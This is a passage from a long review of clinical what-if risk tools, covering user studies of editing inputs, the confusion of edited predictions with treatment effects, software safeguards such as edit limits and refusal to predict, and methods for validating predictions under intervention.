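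Adding the editor to the similar heartbeats had no measurable benefit. Participants always used the editor last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. With only four wrong predictions per display, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Rejecting a wrong prediction did not always lead to a correct diagnosis, because participants often asked for more information instead.

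The recordings show that edits can both help and mislead. Ten participants used the editor to test specific ideas. One physician thought the model had classified a heartbeat as "ventricular ectopic", a type of abnormal beat, because it was narrow. When the physician stretched the beat, the prediction moved towards normal as expected, which made the physician more confident in the original diagnosis.

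But another participant said that the main spike in ventricular ectopic beats should be broad, as textbooks also teach. If the first physician was thinking of that spike, the edit strengthened their confidence in a rule that was backwards. The edit could show only that the model responded to width, not that the model or the physician was right to do so.

Five participants sometimes could not explain an edit's effect. They would make a heartbeat look more abnormal, and the prediction would move towards normal. The cause was probably too few training examples, since one abnormal type made up only 2.7% of the data. Participants sensibly relied less on the model, but they did not work out what was wrong with it.

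The medical students often did not know what to test. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a similar divide among clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. Senior clinicians questioned the data to test the model's logic, while junior ones relied more on the system's summary. This comparison is weak evidence by itself because it rests on screen recordings of only nine senior and three junior clinicians. But it is plausible that people need to know what prediction to expect before they can recognise an unexpected one.

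### Explanations and reliance

Many displays offer a ready-made counterfactual explanation instead of letting users change the inputs themselves. The explanation can give a single value that would change the prediction, such as a blood pressure of 130, or a range, such as 120 to 135. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared both kinds against no explanation, and measured how much people relied on the AI instead of asking whether they trusted it. Only the ranges increased reliance significantly, and the effect disappeared when participants could not see key inputs.

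A display that makes people accept every prediction more readily will improve their decisions when the model is more accurate than they are and worsen them when it is less accurate. The heartbeat study is more informative on this point because it reports results for correct and wrong predictions separately.

Clinicians may also prefer other kinds of explanation. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (Seelam, Yang and colleagues, 2026), eight perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, preferred decision trees to tables of probabilities and to written descriptions of how the case would have to differ for another action to be appropriate. Experts on the research team wrote the recommendations by hand, so the study could not measure whether any format helped people spot a real model's mistakes.

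### Evidence on clinical decisions

The what-if function in SepsisLab, the sepsis tool described earlier, is clearly linked to the decision whether to order a laboratory test. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes its evaluation with five physicians and a nurse, who thought aloud as they explored ten patient records. Half of the records were from people who had developed sepsis.

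All six clinicians said they would use the system's suggestions about which tests to order. Two said the what-if predictions also helped them understand the model. One warned against showing too much information at once. The researchers had found the six through colleagues and personal contacts, and had designed the system partly around their complaints about an existing sepsis alert. The evaluation had no comparison group and did not measure whether the clinicians ordered better tests or recognised sepsis sooner.

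The developers tested the algorithm on past records. With all laboratory results removed, the model's C statistic was 0.79. Restoring the 9.6% of results that the algorithm chose raised the C statistic to 0.89, almost as high as the 0.90 with every result. This is good evidence that the algorithm can find informative tests, assuming that clinicians follow its advice and the results come back in time.

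A test that makes the model more certain helps the patient only if the result could change the treatment. One physician said that if the model needed certain tests, "I will order those labs," which suggests that users may not always consider whether the results would matter for treatment.

In the diabetes study, most of the health professionals relied on their own knowledge to suggest how to lower a patient's risk. They found the recommendations from DiCE, the scenario software described in the previous section, too general, and felt that information about diet and medication was missing. Their caution may have been wise, because the dashboard labelled a recommended change in a measurement as "easy" if it was within 10% of the current value. By that rule, lowering BMI from 33 to 30 counts as easy, although it means losing about 8 kg for someone who is 1.65 m tall.

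### Reading an edit as a treatment effect

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether users mistake an edited prediction for the effect of treatment. Indirect evidence suggests that many do.

One health professional who tried the diabetes dashboard said that patients could see what would happen with lower blood sugar and "how it improves their health". Another thought that watching the graph change would motivate patients. But the dashboard's model was a logistic regression fitted to patient records, so its prediction for a lower blood sugar was not an estimate of a treatment's effect.

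In one of the RICO recordings, a practitioner told a 65-year-old smoker that his ten-year risk was 15%. The practitioner then changed the smoking field and said that the man's risk came down to 9.6%, and that he could expect to reach 83 instead of 78 without a heart attack or stroke. The man replied, "You haven't told me anything I didn't already know."

If we apply the published effect of quitting that Lin and colleagues used, this man's risk would fall to about 11% (confidence interval 9.3% to 12.8%). The figure he heard is possible but near the optimistic end of that interval, and he was not told that it was uncertain.

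It would be unfair to blame the practitioner, because the researchers had asked the JBS3 group to show patients "the effect of intervention", and JBS3 labels these edits as interventions. Designers of newer systems describe them in similar terms. According to *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, what-if analysis helps clinicians evaluate how changes in treatment plans could affect patients' outcomes by letting them change the inputs and view the new prediction. Two of the clinicians who tried SepsisLab asked for its what-if analysis to be extended from missing test results to the effects of treatment.

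These remarks do not show how often the misreading occurs or whether it changes anyone's decisions. Some of the speakers may have understood the difference and used shorthand. An experiment could settle this by showing doctors an edit that changes the predicted risk in the wrong direction. For example, it could test whether doctors conclude that a patient should stop taking blood pressure tablets when unticking "On blood pressure treatment?" lowers the predicted risk. Most would probably not, because they know that the drugs work. Edits that exaggerate a real benefit are more dangerous, because the result doesn't look odd.

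It is equally uncertain whether users notice implausible patients. In the two studies in the previous section where clinicians assessed generated scenarios, they caught some faults and seem to have missed others, but neither study planted impossible values to test this. Researchers could easily plant a blood pressure of 100/100 and check whether people still notice the fault when the display shows a precise risk beside it.

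### Motivation, behaviour and health

Most of the RICO patients said the health check had affected them, though the changes they described were small. One man bought a blood pressure monitor, and the woman who did not know how to lower her 4.8% risk cut down on cheese. A 65-year-old man said seeing his percentages fall on the screen had helped persuade him to change his lifestyle.

Patients in the QRISK2 group reported changes too. One brought an exercise machine in from the garage to use while watching television. All these changes were self-reported, and RICO did not measure whether the patients' blood pressure, smoking or cholesterol improved. The interviews are good evidence that people find editing memorable, but they cannot show that editing changes behaviour more than a conversation without it.

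Trials of related tools have had modest results. *Consumer Health Informatics to Advance Precision Prevention* (Canfell, Woods and colleagues, 2025) summarises evidence that assessing people's cardiovascular risk has no effect on heart attacks and strokes compared with usual care, though it may slightly reduce blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking in people at high risk. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which digital programmes did not lower cardiovascular risk scores.

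The CONNECT trial gave an interactive phone app to patients at risk of cardiovascular disease. Among 934 participants, the app helped more people meet physical activity targets and somewhat improved blood pressure and LDL cholesterol, but it did not help people take their medicines. Another trial, with 948 participants, tested the effect of giving people personal genetic information about their melanoma risk. After a year, their exposure to ultraviolet light had not changed, but those who received the information had 28% fewer sunburns. Personal risk information can therefore change some behaviour, although neither trial isolated the effect of letting people explore what-if changes to their risk.

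The evidence on heart age is also mixed. Gidlow and colleagues cite a review of four randomised trials that generally favoured heart age over percentages or usual care, but the reviewers had doubts about the trials' quality. Studies that compared heart age directly with percentage risk have not shown that it motivates people more. Another review found that people perceived their risk more accurately, and had stronger intentions to reduce it, when the estimate covered a short period than when it covered more than ten years. This is evidence against the idea that lifetime displays will motivate people by showing larger numbers.

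What-if displays may still be useful even though no effect on heart attacks has been found, because a worthwhile effect could be too small to detect. Suppose a display persuades two extra smokers in every hundred to quit, and quitting lowers their ten-year risk from 18% to 11.7%. The display would prevent about 1.3 events per 1,000 smokers over ten years. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial would need about 1.5 million smokers in each group, compared with only about 2,200 to detect a rise in quitting from 5% to 7%. Quitting is therefore a much more practical outcome to measure, and it is a reasonable substitute for heart attacks because the harm from smoking is so well established.

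### Time, precision and persuasion

The average JBS3 check was only 1.4 minutes longer than the average QRISK2 check, and that difference could be due to chance, so added consultation time is a weak objection to JBS3. A larger problem is that practitioners discussed risk for only about two minutes, which leaves little time to explain what an edited figure means. They did not mention medical treatment in 42% of JBS3 checks, compared with 30% of QRISK2 checks. Many of these patients were at low risk and may not have needed drugs, but moving sliders still takes time away from discussing what to do.

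A figure such as 9.6% or 82.7 years makes a prediction look much more certain than it is. Some RICO patients recognised this, and one dismissed the prediction of how long he would remain free of heart disease as "science fiction". Others accepted the figure and remembered it. Rounding would make the display look less exact, but 10% can still be a poor estimate of what quitting smoking will achieve.

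The main argument for these displays is that they motivate patients, but this aim can conflict with accuracy. Several patients said they would have done more if their risk had been higher. For someone whose risk would fall from 3% to 2%, an accurate display may be a reason to do nothing. A heart age or a lifetime figure makes the same change look more impressive, so a practitioner who wants the patient to exercise has little incentive to show the percentages instead.

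How much an inflated risk reduction matters depends on the decision. Quitting smoking is good advice whether it lowers a patient's risk by four percentage points or by seven, so an inflated figure is unlikely to lead to a bad choice, although it is still misleading. The size of the benefit matters more for a statin, because the patient has to weigh it against possible side effects and years of taking tablets. Someone who would accept the drug for a reduction of five percentage points might refuse it for a reduction of two.

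## Safeguards built into the tool

Software can prevent some misreadings of a risk calculated from edited values. It can restrict edits, check them before the model runs, label the results clearly and control what happens to the edited values afterwards.

Suppose the invented smoker with an 18% ten-year risk is 1.75 m tall and has a BMI of 38, a systolic pressure of 160 mm Hg and a non-HDL cholesterol of 5 mmol/L. His doctor changes the BMI to 22 and nothing else. With the hazard ratio of 1.0215 per unit of BMI that Sperrin and colleagues used, the risk falls to 13.2%. That figure doesn't show that the man would have to lose 49 of his 116 kg.

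### Before the edit

The tool first needs a way to distinguish corrections to a patient's BMI from hypothetical changes. For example, a man who weighs 67 kg and is 1.75 m tall has a BMI of 22, but his record will show 38 if someone typed his height as 1.33 m. Changing 38 to 22 would correct that error and should update the medical record, whereas hypothetical values should appear only on the what-if screen. With a separate button for each purpose, the software could restrict hypothetical edits without blocking corrections.

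Developers also have to decide which fields a hypothetical edit may change. Age, sex, past diagnoses and QRISK3's "On blood pressure treatment?" field should stay fixed. A smoker should be able to become a former smoker but not someone who never smoked. The Japanese simulator in *Operationalizing Longitudinal Causal Discovery Under Real-World Workflow Constraints* limits users to variables from routine health-screening records, so practitioners will have the data, but a treatment may not be able to change every variable.

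Offering named interventions avoids many of these problems. The tool in *Translating clinical trial results into personalized recommendations by considering multiple outcomes* covers one intervention, intensive blood pressure lowering, so the doctor does not have to guess a new blood pressure. A list for the smoker might include a diet programme, a weight-loss drug and surgery, each with its typical result. But a list leaves out anything the developers did not foresee, such as a patient's own plan to lose 5 kg. A slider with sensible limits could cover those cases.

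### During the edit

As the doctor moves the BMI slider, the tool should recalculate and display the man's weight. A label reading "67 kg (49 kg less than now)" might be enough to make the doctor reconsider.

The tool needs to limit the size of the change, based on results that people have achieved with the treatment in question. A range check, such as the one the calculator in *Machine learning risk stratification strategy for multiple myeloma* applies to each input, would not help. A BMI of 22 would pass any such check, however far it is from the patient's current BMI, because it is a healthy value.

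In the Japanese study, health guidance lowered BMI among 107,261 people by an estimated 0.08 to 0.13 by the next annual visit, depending on the year. The doctor's edit is more than 120 times as large. Drugs and surgery can lower BMI much more than guidance can, so each intervention needs its own limit.

The limit should also reflect how long the change lasts. When the researchers used body weight instead of BMI, the estimated effect of guidance was 0.40 kg at the first visit, 0.21 kg at the second and 0.11 kg at the third. A ten-year prediction that assumes permanent weight loss would therefore exaggerate the benefit for many patients.

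The tool should also carry the change through to linked risk factors, as the Japanese simulator does. Suppose the doctor chooses a programme that reduces weight by 10% on average. The man's BMI would fall to 34.2. Using Sperrin and colleagues' figures for the effects of BMI on blood pressure and cholesterol, the possible results are:

| How the tool handles the request | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
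| Accepts a BMI of 22 and changes nothing else | 13.2% |
| Accepts a BMI of 22 and updates blood pressure and cholesterol | 7.5% |
| Limits weight loss to 10% and changes nothing else | 16.7% |
| Limits weight loss to 10% and updates blood pressure and cholesterol | 14.7% |

The original edit contains two errors that partly cancel out. Its weight loss is far too large, but it leaves out the benefits that come through blood pressure and cholesterol. Correcting only the second error would make the prediction much more misleading, so a tool that adds links between risk factors should also limit the size of the change.

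### When the model runs

Before showing a prediction, the tool should check whether the data include enough people like the edited patient. The doctor's original edit might pass, because there are plenty of slim smokers with high blood pressure. If the model also used waist circumference, and the man's was still 124 cm, the check should fail. Without a waist measurement, the tool could detect the problem only by counting how many people with a BMI near 38 later reached 22.

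If an edit fails the check, the tool can warn the user, show a wider range of uncertainty or refuse to give a number.

An experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) suggests that a specific warning can help. In the experiment, 800 people used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Two of the eight apartments in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced them. Half the participants saw a message saying that these apartments had an "unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants deviated more from the model's prices than the others did, which made their estimates more accurate.

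Those warnings were always justified, and participants had nothing else to focus on. In two earlier experiments in the same paper, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them. This difference did not appear in a third experiment. On a what-if screen, a warning should therefore name the conflicting fields and appear next to the prediction.

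Instead of relying on an ordinary confidence interval, a tool could show wider uncertainty by running several models that fit the data about equally well and displaying the range of their predictions. For the two invented models that gave risks of 11.1% and 17.3% at a very low blood pressure, "between 11% and 17%" would reflect the uncertainty better than either number alone.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that hospitals already use to monitor patients for sepsis. It compares each new record with reference sets of patients with and without sepsis, and returns "indeterminate" instead of a prediction if the record is too unlike them. In tests on past records, it did this for about 20% of predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. In the intensive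 care units of a second hospital, COMPOSER produced about 85% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. The two models differed in other ways too, so the "indeterminate" results may not account for the whole improvement.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how users should act on an indeterminate result. They suggest distinguishing between reasons for refusal, so that a clinician might order more tests when a record has many missing values. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system that still rejects unfamiliar records. When COMPOSER's risk score is highly uncertain, a language model considers 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. In the smoker's case, a tool that refuses would be useful if it explained that the data contain no similar weight loss and offered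 the 10% programme instead.

### Where to set the threshold

Any threshold for refusal will block some real but unusual patients and let through some unsupported predictions. Let q be the probability that an edit describes a patient the model can handle, B the harm of blocking such a patient, and S the harm of showing an unsupported number. Refusing is better when

(1 − q) × S > q × B

Suppose users make 1,000 supported edits and 50 unsupported ones. A strict threshold blocks 100 of the supported edits and 45 of the unsupported ones. A loose threshold blocks 10 supported edits and 30 unsupported ones. The strict threshold therefore blocks 15 more unsupported edits but also 90 more supported ones, so it is better only if showing a prediction for an unsupported edit is more than six times as harmful as blocking a supported one.

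The harm from an unsupported prediction depends on the decision it informs. The harm may be small for a decision about weight loss, but a falsely low risk estimate could be fatal if it leads a doctor to withhold treatment. If the tool blocks unsupported predictions, people with rare diseases or from small ethnic groups could lose access to it most often.

Conformal prediction, the method behind COMPOSER's refusals, lets developers choose roughly what share of genuine patient records the tool refuses. It ranks each new record by how unusual it is compared with a reference group. If the tool refuses any record more unusual than 95% of that group, it will refuse about 5% of new patients from the same population. To estimate how many unsupported edits the tool will catch, developers would have to test it on deliberately unrealistic records.

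COMPOSER's rejection rates are a poor guide to the right rejection threshold for a what-if tool. It makes repeated predictions for each patient, so a patient whose record it rejects at one point may get a prediction later. In a typical group of patients, it rejected every relevant prediction for only 1.1% of those who developed sepsis. If a what-if tool rejects a doctor's only question, the doctor gets no prediction unless the tool suggests another edit.

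Developers often choose thresholds without weighing such consequences. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 tools that clinicians used or could access. Only 35 of the papers explained how the tool sorted patients into categories, and 17 of those used an arbitrary threshold. These thresholds separated risk levels, but developers could easily choose thresholds for detecting unfamiliar patients in the same arbitrary way.

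A warning does less harm than a refusal when the patient is real, so it can have a stricter threshold. But frequent warnings lose their effect. In the example above, only 45 of the strict threshold's 145 warnings would be justified, compared with 30 of 40 for the loose one. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites evidence that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

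Rarer alerts may get more attention. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) followed COMPOSER's use in two emergency departments. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without acknowledging them. Of patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4%. The study compared periods before and after the system was introduced, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. It also did not separate the effect of the refusals from that of the rest of the system.

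Making warnings almost impossible to override can delay treatment. In a trial with 1,981 clinicians, a nearly "hard stop" alert discouraged them from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians complied with 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. A review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients' treatment had been delayed, though none of them was harmed.

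Blocking a what-if edit is less drastic than blocking a prescription, because the doctor can still prescribe the treatment. Even so, a tool should block an edit only when the values are contradictory or impossible, or when a wrong number could do serious harm. For other unusual edits, a warning that the user can override is a better default.

### On the display

If the tool lets the doctor view both the raw edit and the treatment estimate, the label for the raw edit could read, "The model predicts 13% for a similar person with a BMI of 22. This is not the expected effect of losing weight." The label for the treatment estimate could read, "Estimated risk with the weight-loss programme: 15%, compared with 18% now."

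Some evidence suggests that such wording matters. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked members of the public to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some participants learned only that an AI system predicted a low salary for him. Others also read, for example, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if he had owned an office plant. These statements made participants more willing to recommend the changes but did not alter how well they thought each factor predicted salary.

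In a second experiment, with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note that "AI systems learn correlations in data" and that the system's explanations did not identify the causes of higher salaries. People who saw the statements with this note were about as willing to recommend the changes as people who saw only the prediction. The note had its own page and appeared again before the questions, so a small disclaimer at the bottom of a medical screen might have much less effect.

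The display should also name the source of each estimate. In the smoker's case, the baseline risk comes from patient records, the expected weight loss from a trial, and the links to blood pressure and cholesterol from genetic studies. The blood pressure tool described above shows the baseline risk separately from the change due to treatment, for both benefits and side effects. Some clinicians interviewed for *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* thought important facts, such as which hospital supplied the training data, should be visible immediately. Technical details could appear on request.

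Most tools give little information about how uncertain their estimates are. Of the 90 tools in Gray and colleagues' review that expressed uncertainty, 68 gave only a simple probability. An estimate of 15% gives the smoker's chance of having a heart attack or stroke, but not how uncertain that figure is. If participants in the programme lose between 5% and 15% of their weight, his estimated risk ranges from 16% to 13%. Uncertainty in the other effects would widen this range.

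The Japanese simulator instead hides the number for an effect if its 95% confidence interval includes zero, and displays the message "no statistically detectable effect". This prevents users from relying on noise, but they may conclude that the treatment does not work. The New Zealand weighting analysis would have produced this message for quitting smoking under an equivalent rule, because its data were too imprecise.

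The rule also doesn't screen out biased estimates. For one year, the Japanese model estimated that health guidance raised diastolic pressure by 0.36 mm Hg (interval 0.13 to 0.61). The simulator would display such an effect because the interval excludes zero, although confounding seems a more likely explanation than harm from the guidance.

Information about similar real patients can make a prediction easier to judge if the comparison is relevant. For the smoker, the tool should show how many people with a BMI near 38 joined the programme and what happened to them. Showing people who already had a BMI of 22 would repeat the original mistake. Four of the 12 clinicians interviewed for *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* warned that a poorly chosen comparison group could introduce bias.

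Risk estimates in whole numbers are usually precise enough. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) showed 3,422 American adults an invented kidney cancer risk of about 2%, either as a whole number or with up to three decimal places. People who saw "2%" found it slightly more believable and remembered it better. Those who saw decimals had 30% to 39% lower odds of remembering the figure even approximately.

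Rounding makes a number more believable, which helps only if the number is trustworthy, so it cannot replace the earlier checks. Rounding can also distort small changes. A fall from 11.4% to 10.6% would appear as no change, while a fall from 11.6% to 10.4% would appear as two percentage points. The tool should calculate the difference before rounding and could describe both falls as "about 1 point".

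### After the consultation

If the software saved the hypothetical BMI in the smoker's record, he might miss treatment for obesity or receive a drug dose calculated for a man of 67 kg. The false value could also enter the data for a future model. The what-if screen should therefore work on a temporary copy of the record, keep the original values visible and discard the edits when the doctor closes it. If the doctor wants to document the discussion, the note should label the lower risk as a projection.

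A separate log could store the original and edited values, the model version, the result and any warnings the user overrode. Developers could then find out how often clinicians make unsupported edits. Shashikumar and colleagues similarly suggest that a change in COMPOSER's weekly or monthly rate of refusals could prompt a review of the model. Beretta's editing tool stores no user interactions, which protects privacy but makes such monitoring impossible. A hospital that keeps logs would have to protect them like other patient data.

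No published study seems to have compared clinical what-if editing with and without any of these safeguards. The available evidence comes mostly from other settings:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed fields and named interventions | Existing tools use them, but without a comparison against free editing |
| Recalculated fields | Ordinary software practice |
| Links between risk factors | Built into models and a prototype, but not tested with users |
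| Limits based on treatment results | Proposed |
| Check of data support | Tested on altered patient records, but not with users |
| Warning about an unusual combination | Tested with users estimating apartment prices |
| Wider uncertainty for unsupported edits | Proposed |
| Refusal to predict | Used in hospitals for sepsis alerts |
| Different labels for model exploration and treatment | Similar note tested with the public on salary predictions |
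| Sources of effects and similar patients | Supported by interviews with clinicians |
| Whole numbers | Tested with the public in a mock risk calculator |
| Temporary edits and separate logs | Proposed |

### Separate modes for auditing and patient care

These restrictions can hide faults in the model. If the doctor could lower the smoker's BMI to 12, a level of severe starvation, the model would predict a risk of 10.8%, lower than at any healthy weight. That result is useless for the patient, but it reveals that the formula treats all weight loss as beneficial. A tool that stopped at a 10% weight loss would not show this. Locking the blood pressure treatment field would likewise hide that the model appears to treat the drug as harmful.

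One safeguard is to provide two modes. An audit mode would let users change any field and see the raw prediction, even for impossible patients. The checks would still run, but would only describe the problem. This mode would use invented or anonymous records and avoid words such as "treatment" and "benefit". A patient-care mode would offer named interventions, apply the limits and show estimates of treatment effects.

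Beretta describes two existing tools for developers. Prospector lets data scientists change a patient's values to understand and improve a model, and the What-If Tool helps practitioners refine models with little coding. Beretta's own tool instead lets ordinary users change the inputs freely. To preserve that freedom, Beretta suggests using visual cues or light warnings for unrealistic edits, but has not yet built or tested them.

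Clinicians should have access to audit mode too. They may recognise faults that developers miss, as some physicians did when they edited heartbeats in the study by Suresh and colleagues. A doctor may also have good reason to doubt a prediction during a consultation. The patient-care mode could include a button that copies the record, without the patient's name, into audit mode, which would look clearly different on screen.

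Separate modes would not remove every risk. A hurried doctor could still report an audit result as if it were a treatment effect, and the extra step might discourage other doctors from investigating a suspicious prediction. Developers would also need to audit the patient-care mode, because its added limits and treatment effects can contain errors that the raw model does not.

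## Testing, reporting and regulation before clinical use

Researchers validate an ordinary prediction by comparing it with what happened to the patient, which they cannot do for an edited patient. The invented smoker's edited risk, for example, is 10.4%. Following people who don't smoke can test whether that figure is right for non-smokers, but not whether it is right for this smoker after quitting.

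A model with good calibration and discrimination can therefore still be wrong about how changing an input, such as a treatment, would affect a patient. The model in an earlier example was perfectly calibrated, yet it made a helpful blood pressure drug look harmful.

Researchers who build models to predict risk under an intervention have often not tested those predictions. Keogh and van Geloven point out that none of the 13 studies in the 2021 scoping review of such methods assessed how well its predictions performed. Several partial tests exist, but each can miss serious errors.

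### Direction checks

The simplest test is to improve a patient's values and see whether the predicted risk falls. Qu and Färber (2026), in *Vital Trace*, did this with a system that combines language models with 21 hand-written rules. It predicts whether intensive care patients will soon need drugs to raise their blood pressure, help with breathing or kidney support. Qu and Färber made four kinds of edit to abnormal readings:

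- If mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg, they set it to 75.
- If lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, was rising, they marked it as stable and capped it at 2.0.
- If creatinine was high or rising, they lowered it to 80% of its baseline, but not below 0.8, and marked it as stable.
- If blood oxygen saturation was below 92%, they set it to 95%, and if the patient was taking more than 24 breaths a minute, they set the rate to 20.

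With the language model that gave the most accurate predictions, predicted risk moved in the expected direction in 85% of checks on one American database and 83% on another. The same model scored 71% and 70% when used alone.

These scores are weak evidence of accuracy. On the second database, the version with the highest score for direction, 84%, had an average C statistic of only 0.54, so it ranked patients barely better than chance. The rules also make the test easier to pass. One of them raises the patient's instability score when mean arterial pressure is below 65, and setting the pressure to 75 switches that rule off.

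Direction checks are still worth doing because they take little effort and can expose gross faults. They would flag the blood pressure treatment field in QRISK3, and the intensive care models in which a worse creatinine or sodium value lowered the predicted risk. But they cannot detect an exaggerated benefit. A model that lowered the smoker's predicted risk from 18% to 5% would pass, just like one that lowered it to 11.7%.

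### Comparison with trials

Trials can test the size of a predicted change as well as its direction. Hingorani and Vallance ran a simple version of this test by entering a statin trial's average participant into their program. A stricter version uses individual participants' records. Because trials assign treatment at random, researchers can compare the model's predictions without treatment with events in the control group, and its predictions with treatment with events in the treatment group.

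A model can match a trial's average result and still be wrong for individual patients. Suppose a model predicts that a drug will lower everyone's risk by three percentage points, but the drug actually lowers it by five points for half of the participants and by one point for the rest. The average effect in the trial would match the prediction exactly. Finding the error would require comparing groups of patients within the trial, and many trials are too small for that.

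The trial must also be independent of the model. If developers copied a treatment effect from a trial into their model, comparing the model with that trial mainly checks whether they did the calculations correctly.

### Varying the assumed effects

Sperrin and colleagues distinguish whether the treatment effects built into their models are right from whether the predicted risks are accurate if those effects are right. The validation assumed the effects were right, so the average calibration gap of 0.1 percentage points reported earlier for several of the models measures only the accuracy of the predicted risks under that assumption.

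They then repeated the validation with drug effects 10% or 20% smaller or larger than the models assumed. Calibration and discrimination hardly changed across the whole cohort, probably because few people took the drugs. At the first visit, only about 3% were on statins and 7% on antihypertensives, so most people's outcomes needed little or no adjustment.

A patient's predicted benefit is much more sensitive than overall calibration to errors in the assumed effect of lowering blood pressure. Jane, the team's example patient, has a ten-year risk of 16.9%, which falls to 10.7% if her systolic pressure drops by 20 mm Hg. If the true effect were 20% weaker on the logarithmic scale, her risk would fall only to 11.7%, and if it were 20% stronger, to 9.7%. Her benefit could therefore range from 5.2 to 7.2 percentage points, although the overall calibration would look almost the same.

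The results for people already on treatment are less reassuring. Among men who took statins at the first visit, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 2.3 points, and the C statistic was 0.63. Changing the assumed statin effect by 20% in either direction left the gap between 2.1 and 2.6 points, so an error of that size would not explain the poor fit. Calibration also drifted slightly and discrimination fell at later visits, which is a concern for a tool that doctors use repeatedly.

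### Censoring and reweighting

Keogh and van Geloven developed a test that uses ordinary patient records to estimate how often the outcome would have occurred if everyone had followed a particular treatment strategy, such as never taking a statin. Researchers do not need to assume the treatment effect. They stop counting a patient's follow-up when the patient departs from the strategy (artificial censoring) and give extra weight to similar patients who kept to it.

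In this invented example, 1,000 people start without statins, and a model predicts their average ten-year risk if they never take them. Half have high cholesterol and a 20% risk of a heart attack or stroke in each five-year period. The other half have lower cholesterol and a 10% risk. At five years, among those who are still well, doctors prescribe statins to three-quarters of the high-cholesterol group and a fifth of the other group.

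| | High cholesterol | Lower cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Events in years 1 to 5 | 100 | 50 |
| Still well at five years | 400 | 450 |
| Start a statin (censored) | 300 | 90 |
| Stay off statins | 100 | 360 |
| Weight | 4 | 1.25 |
| Events in years 6 to 10 | 20 | 36 |
| Weighted events in years 6 to 10 | 80 | 45 |

The weights are inverse probabilities, as in the earlier blood pressure example, so each of the 100 high-cholesterol people who stayed off statins represents four people. Adding the early events to the weighted later ones gives 150 + 125 = 275 events, or a risk of 27.5%. This is correct because the risks without statins are 36% in one group and 19% in the other.

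Two simpler calculations give wrong answers. Counting only the people who never took a statin gives 206 events among 610 people, or 33.8%. That group includes everyone who had an early event but leaves out many who stayed well long enough to get a prescription. Censoring without weights gives 25.3%, because most of the people censored have high cholesterol. A model that correctly predicted 27.5% would seem to underestimate risk under the first calculation and overestimate it under the second.

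Researchers can use the same weights to estimate a calibration curve and a C statistic. In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, the method gave correct results when its assumptions held, and detected models deliberately made inaccurate. When the assumptions did not hold, the results were biased, though usually less than those from counting only the people who followed the strategy.

They also tested a model on American records of people waiting for a liver transplant. The outcome was death, or removal from the waiting list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The ratios of observed to predicted risk were 0.98 and 1.06, so both averages were close to the observed risks. But the C statistic was 0.75 without a transplant and 0.56 with one. The model could identify who was in most danger on the waiting list,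 but was poor at predicting who would do badly after a transplant.

The test requires records of when patients started and stopped treatment, and of every important confounder, including those the model does not use. It also requires a strategy that people followed, such as starting a statin and continuing to take it. Having a BMI of 22 instead of 38 is not a strategy in this sense, because it does not specify what anyone did.

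As in any weighted analysis, a few people with very large weights can dominate the result when positivity nearly fails. The effective sample size measures this problem. For weights w, it is

(Σw)² / Σw²

In the original example, the 460 people who stayed off statins provide about as much information as 334 equally weighted people. If only one person remained in the high-cholesterol group, the 361 people left would provide less information than five equally weighted people, and the estimated risk would be either 19.5% or 59.5%, depending on that one person's outcome.

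### The test on British records

Sperrin and colleagues applied the approach to their two-component model, which combines an ordinary baseline prediction with causal effects for later changes. They assessed its accuracy for people who kept the same statin and antihypertensive status for ten years. Because their data recorded events by the day, they used different estimators from those used by Keogh and van Geloven. The estimators worked well in a simulation of 500,000 people in which the model was correct. One gave an observed risk of 41.8%, while the model predicted 41.3%.

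On the real records, the model appeared miscalibrated. The average gap was 0.5 to 0.9 points for women, depending on the estimator. For men, two estimators gave 1.0 and the third gave 3.9. The errors were in the same direction for both sexes.

The weights suggest these figures are unreliable. The median weight for men was about 2, but the largest was 3.3 million, more than three times the number of men in the validation data. Few people stayed on one treatment for the whole period. Of 8,463 men who started on a statin alone, only 551 stayed on a statin alone and remained under observation for ten years.

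Among people on neither drug at the start, censoring cut total follow-up by roughly 15% but removed about half of the events, evidently because doctors had prescribed the drugs to the people at highest risk. The weights could correct for this only if the records captured nearly everything that influenced those prescriptions.

Sperrin and colleagues then used similar weights to estimate the effects of the drugs, which trials have measured. Statins appeared to raise cardiovascular risk by 57% to 83% over one and three years, whereas trials show a reduction of about 25%. Antihypertensives also appeared harmful over these periods. At ten years, the relative risk for statins ranged from 0.32 to 28.5, depending on the calculation. The effective sample size for 9.5 million untreated people was 1. The results for women and men are almost identical and list the same number of untreated people, so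 the analysis may not have separated the sexes.

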